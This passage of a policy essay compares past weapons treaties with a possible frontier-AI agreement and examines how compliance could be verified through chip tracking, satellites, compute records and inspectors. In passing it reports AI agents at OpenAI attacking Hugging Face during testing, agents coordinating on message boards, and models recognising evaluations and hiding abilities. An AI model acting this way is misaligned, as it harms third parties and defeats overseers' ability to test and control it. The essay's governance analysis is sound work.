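### Nuclear weapons: two powers write the rules

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the non-proliferation treaty. Each produced its own draft in 1965. They disagreed mainly about an American plan to share control of some nuclear weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany. They settled the dispute in private and gave the committee identical drafts in August 1967, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

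Other countries then won real changes to the text. The final version includes the duty to negotiate on disarmament, a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a 25-year limit, after which the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

Inspection was easier to arrange because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957. But West Germany and Japan, which had growing nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, worried that inspectors would take their commercial secrets while American plants stayed closed to inspection. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants too. Inspectors also don't need to see everything in a plant, because they track nuclear material at certain points.

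In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit. But the treaty had a serious gap. Iraq joined, accepted inspections of the sites it declared, and ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then wrote an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

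This case supports starting with the states that have the technology, since two governments wrote most of the text. It also shows what other states can add by taking part. But those two governments used the treaty to restrain other states while keeping their own weapons. A close AI equivalent would be a US-Chinese agreement to keep frontier AI away from other countries. Such an agreement would do nothing to prevent either country from losing control of its own systems.

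### Chemical weapons: industry helps the inspectors

A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Negotiators in Geneva began discussing a full ban in 1968 and made little progress for years. In 1984 the United States proposed that any party could have any site inspected at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted this only in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev. The two countries then exchanged data on their stockpiles, and in 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The Geneva conference finished the treaty in 1992.

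Through the 1980s the negotiators kept a "rolling text", a working draft with brackets around the disputed passages. When relations between the two powers improved, the negotiators had already done much of the drafting.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. One ingredient of mustard gas is also used in ballpoint pen ink. Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets, but they also disliked the publicity when Iraq used poison gas in the 1980s and reporters traced some of its supplies to Western firms. American, European and Japanese trade associations sent experts to advise the negotiators, and companies let officials practise inspections in their plants before the treaty existed.

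These trials helped the negotiators work out rules that companies could accept. Under "managed access", a plant may cover sensitive equipment during a surprise inspection if it can show in some other way that it is obeying the treaty. The treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, so that the strictest rules apply to those with few commercial uses.

The industry then helped get the treaty ratified. Parties may not trade certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and the American chemical industry's association told senators that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

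The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Cheating has continued on a smaller scale. Syria joined in 2013, and the inspectorate's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. No party requested a surprise inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although the negotiators had spent a long time arguing about them.

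People who want UN treaty talks can fairly cite this case, because a UN-linked forum working by consensus produced a binding, verifiable treaty. But years of technical drafting came first, which supports those who would build shared understanding before anything else. The deal between the two leading powers then made the universal treaty possible, and without it negotiators would probably not have resolved the disputed parts of the draft.

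### Biological weapons: the ban came first and the inspectors never did

In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, since a ban on them looked easier to get. Its 1969 draft treaty would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme that year, and in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that left out this power. Under the final treaty, a country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

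When the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union was already building a secret biological weapons programme that would employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and it was only in 1992 that Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

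From 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The draft was about 200 pages long and provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, saying that it would not detect violations and would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits.

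Drug companies had more to fear from inspections than chemical companies did, because a sample of a valuable microbe may be the whole product, much as a copy of a model's weights is the model. Inspectors also had less to find. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and a small team can clean up before inspectors arrive.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, which put verification back on the agenda. The group works by consensus. After its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

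That figure overstates how close the talks are to finishing. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that no state has to stand by the passages it has agreed to if the whole report fails. On the session's first day, several delegations refused to confirm wording that they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, had to set aside some of the most divisive subjects, including the role of consensus in the bodies that the report would create.

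The report would set up one mechanism to review new science and another to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. It would not create an inspectorate, but it would list what later talks on verification might cover. In August the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" even in that list. Some countries also want trade in biological materials made easier, while others want to keep the right to restrict it, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Any bargain over access to AI would run into much the same dispute.

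The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, expects agreement but warned in August that without it "the whole process risks imploding".

The treaty has still done some good. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. This is modest support for negotiating a narrow ban soon. Supporters of a ban on AI help with biological weapons often suggest that inspections could be added later, but states have been trying to add them to the existing treaty for more than thirty years. Anyone who wants inspections should try to get at least a basic version into the first text, while governments still have something to trade for it.

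### Autonomous weapons: how consensus wore down a mandate

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which began in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The experts' instructions have changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they were told to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed to describe the weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Even that was on the condition that nothing was agreed until everything was (GGE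 on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

Outside the convention, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee in October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States had its own proposal for a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

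The convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reported that states then spent much of the week in informal talks behind closed doors. One government had therefore kept the other stakeholders out of most of the discussion before substantive talks began.

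Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposed mandate changed during the week.

| When | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
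| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and part of his account comes from what delegates said in the corridors. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

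Consensus produced this result because failure would hurt one side much more than the other. If the talks collapsed, Russia would remain free to build the weapons it wanted, while the countries that wanted rules would have nothing to show for more than a decade of work. Meyer, who was also Brazil's envoy at these talks, told journalists, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands". The majority therefore had a reason to offer a weaker text each time Russia refused.

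The rule also let other governments keep quiet. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, while Meyer said that "nobody's innocent". Without a recorded vote, it is hard to tell which governments were relying on Russia to object for them. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in the Guardian, describes European and NATO countries as willing to accept a new protocol but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law.

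States now have two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying a binding result is "still open". She is right, but Russia and the United States can each still block it. "Diplomats are very slow," Meyer says in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and the mandate is a small step forward from "possible measures" in 2021.

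Consensus does not always prevent agreement. In 1995 the parties to this same convention used it to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had come to depend on them, and the chemical weapons treaty also passed by consensus. Under that rule, the outcome depends on how much the least willing government will accept. Voting would have given the majority the negotiations it wanted in November, as it did for the Cybercrime Convention, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to join the resulting treaty.

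Of the three views on frontier AI, this case most supports the claim that the leading powers have to agree first. It counts against the view that shared understanding brings commitments, because twelve years of expert discussion produced a usable description of the weapons but didn't persuade Russia or the United States to accept a ban. Supporters of binding rules can answer that they should negotiate outside this forum, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That might work for a weapon that one country can usefully give up even if others keep it.

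### What the successes share, and whether frontier AI has it

No leading power in these four cases accepted a treaty that took away a weapon it still considered decisive. The nuclear powers kept their nuclear weapons. By the time the United States gave up biological and chemical weapons, its leaders thought they could deter enemies without them. The Soviet Union kept the biological weapons it had promised to destroy. Washington and Beijing currently treat frontier AI as decisive. They could change their view, as the Soviet Union changed its policy on chemical weapons within a few years, but negotiators can't count on it.

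The nuclear and chemical treaties also gave inspectors physical things to count, such as uranium, chemicals and factories. Inspectors could similarly count the chips and data centres used for frontier AI, but a finished model is only a file, and it is unclear whether counting hardware would be enough.

Joining earlier treaties also gave countries better access to trade. A country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has more trouble buying civilian reactors, and one outside the Chemical Weapons Convention can't buy some ordinary chemicals from members. Access to advanced chips could give countries a similar reason to join an AI treaty, but only if the United States and China both withheld chips from outsiders.

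AI developers may not help with an agreement as much as the chemical industry did. Chemical companies earned very little from nerve gas, so they could support a ban and argue only about the inspections. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the developers' best products, so they are more likely to help design tests and incident reports than to support a cap on what they may build.

They could begin with trial inspections, which chemical companies hosted years before any treaty required them to. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research did something roughly similar when they spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. A trial with experts from several governments would show which records a company can open safely and which questions it can't answer, without anyone having to settle the limits first.

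### Four cases are not many

These four treaties all concern weapons, and a different selection could support a different conclusion. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defences that both considered vital, and each used satellites to check on the other. Rivals can therefore accept limits on something that matters to them, although these two negotiated alone and outside the UN. In 1996 India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in the Geneva conference. Other states took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote, but the treaty is still not in force.

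These cases show what is possible and where talks tend to break down, but they can't be used to calculate the odds of an AI treaty. The most useful comparison is between the chemical treaty and the failed biological protocol, because many of the same governments negotiated both in Geneva within about ten years, and both needed consensus. The chemical industry helped with the treaty, while the drug industry resisted the protocol, and chemical plants were easier to inspect. The comparison is still imperfect, because a new American president who was more sceptical of treaties took office in 2001, just before the biological talks collapsed.

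### AI is civilian, commercial and fast

Weapons treaties already exist for chemistry and biology, which are mostly civilian fields, so the fact that AI is mostly a civilian product does not by itself rule them out as a model. Negotiators dealt with civilian uses by banning purposes instead of substances. Under the chemical treaty, any poisonous chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a suitable type and quantity. The rule therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

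A purpose test would suit misuse of AI fairly well, since helping a terrorist make a virus is a forbidden purpose whichever model is used. It would do much less to prevent loss of control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's purpose was to test its models, which almost any treaty would permit.

Commercial interests don't make a treaty impossible either. In 1987, after about nine months of talks, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit ozone-damaging chemicals that companies sold for refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol came into force in 1989, and its parties can tighten the limits by a vote that binds all of them, without new ratification. But the largest producer, DuPont, had come to support international limits and could expect to sell substitutes, while frontier AI developers have no substitute for capability.

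The record of earlier talks does least to rebut the part of the objection about speed. Under the chemical treaty, governments can revise the lists of chemicals without negotiating a new treaty, and they first did so in 2019, about 20 months after an attack in Britain with the nerve agent Novichok. That was quick for diplomacy but slow compared with the growth in AI agents' abilities that the Scientific Panel reported. Meyer told the biological weapons group in August that AI was already helping to design viruses not seen in nature. He also warned that unless the group found a way for the 2027 review conference to act at once, some decisions might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

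## Whether compliance could be checked, and by whom

A treaty would do little good if nobody could tell who was complying. A limit on large training runs would be the easiest rule to check, a duty to test models before release would be harder, and a ban on a particular use would be the hardest.

### What inspectors would have to see

A large training run leaves physical traces because it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, and as much electricity as a town uses, for months at a time. Inspectors would have to find every group of chips big enough to break the limit and work out how much computing each group did for a single model, but they would not have to understand the model itself.

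To check whether developers had met a duty to test their models, inspectors would have to know which models exist and confirm that each developer ran the required tests properly and released the same model it had tested. Developers keep adjusting their models, and a small adjustment can remove a safeguard while using very little computing power. Inspectors could not use a list of products to find models that a company keeps for its own use.

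A single conversation might violate a ban on use. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can record what people ask it, but inspectors would have to read customers' private messages or trust the company's filters. When the weights are public, people can run the model on their own computers, where neither the developer nor an inspector will see the conversation. Inspectors under a treaty would therefore probably have to check whether companies block dangerous requests, and leave the police to deal with individual users.

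Unfortunately, the measures that are easiest to check are generally the hardest to agree on. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, and a cap on training would be among the hardest.

The most detailed studies of verification concentrate on large-scale computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, considered only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Checking anything smaller could mean intruding on ordinary computers. They divided the task into four checks:

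- The developer really did the computing it declared.
- The declared work obeys the rule.
- Known data centres did no other large piece of work that the developer left out.
- No large data centres are missing from the declarations.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole system is roughly as strong as the weakest of them.

### Finding the chips

Each state would first declare who owns large numbers of AI chips and where the chips are. Inspectors could check declarations of new chips fairly easily because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a declared data centre.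 Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's technology, though they did not consider the legal and commercial obstacles. Tracking chips would also get harder as China builds its own supply chain.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so governments with legal powers should do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

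Declaring where data centres are reveals less than declaring what their chips are doing. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But adversaries could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may become increasingly interested in these sites.

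Governments could try some of these methods on chip exports, where the United States already wants to know whether buyers keep their promises. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and as invasive only during setup. Audits of the computing power that cloud companies rent to customers would be new and more invasive. The paper suggests that export checks could serve as a test for wider AI agreements. This makes technical sense, but China may be reluctant to accept these checks as a neutral safeguard if it first encountered them as an American trade restriction.

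Satellites can help find sites that a state has not declared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, a program that analyses satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Detection would be less likely if a government hid a site, although hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult.

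Satellite images and electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, but neither shows what a data centre is computing. Satellite monitoring would reveal almost nothing secret about the inspected state, since other countries already photograph its territory. Electricity records are useful because data centres use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters and chemical plants, and inspectors would need the power companies to cooperate.

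### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count the chips and check the seals, cameras and meters for tampering, but they couldn't tell by looking at the machines whether they were training a frontier model or doing other work, such as weather forecasting.

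*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification aren't feasible yet but that physical inspections can often substitute for them. Inspections could expose company secrets, though. A skilled inspector might learn how a company connects its chips, and the company would worry about equipment the inspector left behind.

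To establish what the chips did, inspectors would need records of the computing work. One scheme would go roughly like this:

1. The developer declares a training run and stores its code, its data and copies of the model at various stages.
2. It gives the inspectors a short string of characters computed from those files. The string reveals nothing useful about the files, but it would no longer match if the developer changed them later.
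3. Sensors outside the chips record how much power they use, or devices on the network record samples of the data passing between them.
4. The inspectors choose parts of the run at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match.
5. They compare the total amount of declared work with the sensor readings. A large gap suggests that the chips also did something else.

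The margins of error could hide small violations. A developer might also try to produce convincing records of work it never did, and researchers do not yet have complete defences against this.

Security features inside the chips could in principle give a more exact record. But researchers have repeatedly broken such features in other products, and a flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore see more immediate promise in separate devices that engineers could attach to existing chips.

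Experts differ on how soon those devices could be ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress on a long list of problems, most of which had received little or no work by early 2025. One leading approach received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, which is very little for a technology that would have to withstand a determined government.

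*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, proposes recording the traffic where a data centre's machines connect to the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of what the machines did without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. It would not help find undeclared chips, and someone would still have to work out from the evidence whether the developer had broken the rule.

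Harack and colleagues also estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
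| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detailed rules for AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These estimates are encouraging because the researchers deliberately assumed the job would be hard. For example, they assumed developers could spread one training run over many small data centres. But the estimates are expert judgements about systems that nobody has built at full scale, and the five years start only when governments begin the work.

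### Keeping secrets during a check

Inspectors would need to examine frontier developers' most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the report by Harack and colleagues, said that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for the Coca-Cola formula.

One proposal for checking compliance is a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. A developer would send its encrypted model there, and the inspecting side would send its tests. The computers would run the tests and release only the result, so neither side would see the other's material. Some recent chips already have features that support this kind of computing, but nobody knows how well they would withstand attack by a major intelligence agency.

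Automated tests may also give ambiguous results, and a person would then need to look more closely. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors can wipe a computer's memory but not a human expert's, so they suggest letting the expert send out only a yes or no for each question. In an extreme case, the expert might have to live and work in isolation for years afterwards, which they admit would be unworkable in most situations.

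*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. This is a plausible research goal, but for now a government that joined a scheme with strong inspection would have to accept some risk to its companies' secrets.

### Testing models and protecting staff who speak up

Shared evaluations would show whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving useful advice on making a virus. Governments already have some experience testing models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation said in May 2026 that it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic, using chips that hide each side's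 data from the other.

Those institutes tested models from companies that had agreed to cooperate. It would be far harder for a Chinese institute to test an American model, or the reverse, because the two sides would have to protect the test questions as well as the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement of research needs, still lists secure facilities for evaluation. A good result would also prove little if the model had recognised the test and hidden what it could do, a problem the Scientific Panel has already raised.

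Whistleblowers can reveal things that a test or a sensor would miss. Building a frontier model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A treaty could let employees read some of what their employer had declared, give them regular private meetings with inspectors, and reward them for reporting violations. It could limit the meetings to questions about compliance so that they revealed few trade secrets.

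Protected reporting would need no new technology, but it is hard to say how well it would work. A government could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal team, and people in some countries would risk prison by talking to foreign inspectors. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what a company is doing. Still, protected reporting might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face, if the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message boards had recognised the danger.

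### A training limit in numbers

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is one simple calculation such as an addition. A developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach the limit after 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. The chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the site, and nearly five months to visit it before the run reached the limit.

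Now suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to produce a model with the same abilities, while the chips stay the same.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed for the same abilities | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 145 days | Approximate power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 100,000 | 100 MW |
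| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48 days | 33,000 | 33 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 days | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 3,700 | 4 MW |

If the limit stays at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer can, from the first year on, legally train a model as capable as some that the limit originally ruled out. After three years, a run just below the limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations when the treaty started. Inspectors might therefore report full compliance while models became steadily more dangerous.

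The parties could cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep covering the same abilities, but inspectors would soon have to look for much smaller sites. By the third year, a developer willing to wait 145 days could use a site too small for satellites to find reliably. More companies and countries could also afford to break the rule, and more harmless projects would fall under it.

The right threshold is uncertain too. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them, and four included a ban on training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The developer in this example would take about 290 days to reach the highest limit and seven hours to reach the lowest. Visits every few months could help to enforce the highest limit, but the lowest would require continuous records.

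Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing can hold back a dangerous ability indefinitely. They think checks should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments learn about new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Based on the numbers here, a limit that the parties kept lowering might give them two or three years before satellites became much less useful. That could help a lot if governments used the time to improve their defences against engineered viruses and cyber attacks.

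### How good the checks have to be

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses *L* if others find out, with both measured against keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. When *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*), this is negative, so the government does better on average by complying.

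With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/50, or 20%, to deter cheating. A modest inspection system could achieve that. If inspectors visited five times during the 145-day run, and each visit had an independent 5% chance of exposing it, they would have about a 23% chance of detecting it. But once the same model took only 48 days to train, inspectors might have time for only one or two visits, and the chance would fall to between 5% and 10%.

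A government that wants to cheat will also look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 10% in hidden ones, a government that could build a hidden one would face a 10% risk of being caught. That is below the 20% needed to deter it, and spending more on inspecting declared sites would not change its decision.

The calculation depends heavily on what governments expect to gain and lose. If a government thought that secretly building the best AI would be worth 160 instead of 10, and the loss stayed at 40, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80% to deter it. The loss might also shrink, because other states may not dare to punish a country that has gained a decisive advantage. Inspectors would therefore have to report a violation before the training run finished.

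Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to impose the penalty, *L*, by applying sanctions, cutting off chips or ceasing to comply themselves. If they are unlikely to do so, even excellent inspections will not deter anyone.

The formula assumes that somebody decides to cheat, but nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. Penalties might encourage a company to supervise its tests more carefully, but after an accident the inspectors' main task would be to learn of it quickly and warn others.

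### Who would do the inspecting

A treaty could give the work to a new UN agency, to the states themselves, or to national institutes that follow shared rules.

| Inspector | Staff | Access | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UN agency | Hundreds of inspectors and AI specialists from many countries | A right under the treaty to enter sites in every member state | Its own secure computers, strict vetting and penalties for leaks |
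| States inspecting each other | National experts, with help from intelligence agencies | Mutual rights to visit, plus satellites and other intelligence | Escorts for visitors and a jointly guarded data centre |
| National institutes | Larger versions of today's testing teams | Powers under national law, with foreign observers at some tests | Most secrets stay in the country, and other states see the results |

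A UN agency would have the strongest claim to act for everybody. It might also reassure the inspected country, because Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a neutral inspector's motives more than a rival's. Staffing it would be a large job. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. If 500 sites each needed four visits a year, and each visit took a team of four one week, the inspections would require 8,000 weeks of work. That would take 320 inspectors, each spending 25 weeks a year at the sites, plus analysts and managers. The agency would compete with the companies it inspected for many of these inspectors.

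A new agency would also depend on its members for information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the IAEA's methods can offer for AI, so a new agency would have a model to work from. Its powers would be harder to settle. States would have to decide whether the agency could order a data centre to stop work, who would vote on an accusation, and whether the accused state could block the decision. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) left the design of the institution to future research.

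States could start inspecting each other sooner. The United States and China already have large intelligence services, and each has a strong reason to look for cheating by the other. Smaller countries might rely on each power to expose the other's violations, but this would fail if the two agreed to overlook them. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire people from third countries to conduct interviews.

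The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures. This is more likely to be accepted than a proposal for inspections now, because it wouldn't commit either government to a limit.

Checks by national institutes would be the quickest to set up because several countries already have such institutes. Under shared rules, each would check the companies on its own territory. IFP also wants countries with such institutes to build their technical capacity for verification together. But each institute works for a government that may want its own companies to beat foreign competitors. Foreign observers could attend some tests, and an institute from another country could repeat a random selection of them, but this would raise the secrecy problem again.

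American companies have accepted part of this arrangement at home. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The audits could give auditors useful experience, but other governments would learn little from them unless the companies agreed to share the results.

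The best inspector depends on the rule. National institutes are the natural choice for checking a testing requirement, since they have the expertise and can begin with companies that already cooperate. Under a limit on training, each leading power would have to trust that the other was complying, so the United States and China would almost certainly want to check each other directly. A UN agency could later check compliance with the limit across a wider group of countries.

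### What the Dialogue could contribute

The Global Dialogue could help define what inspectors should check. Another UN advisory group, the Scientific Advisory Board, has already written a brief on verifying frontier AI. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the brief describes verification as independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Governments at the Dialogue could build on this by agreeing on what counts as a large training run, how often experts should revise that threshold, and what a declaration should contain. Companies could explain which records they keep, and smaller countries could say what evidence they would need before trusting a result.

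Running the system would require inspectors, secure computers and a right to enter data centres, and the Dialogue has none of these. It also meets too rarely to respond to a violation. The Geneva session ends 300 days before the New York session starts, and in that time the developer with 100,000 chips could reach the limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations twice.
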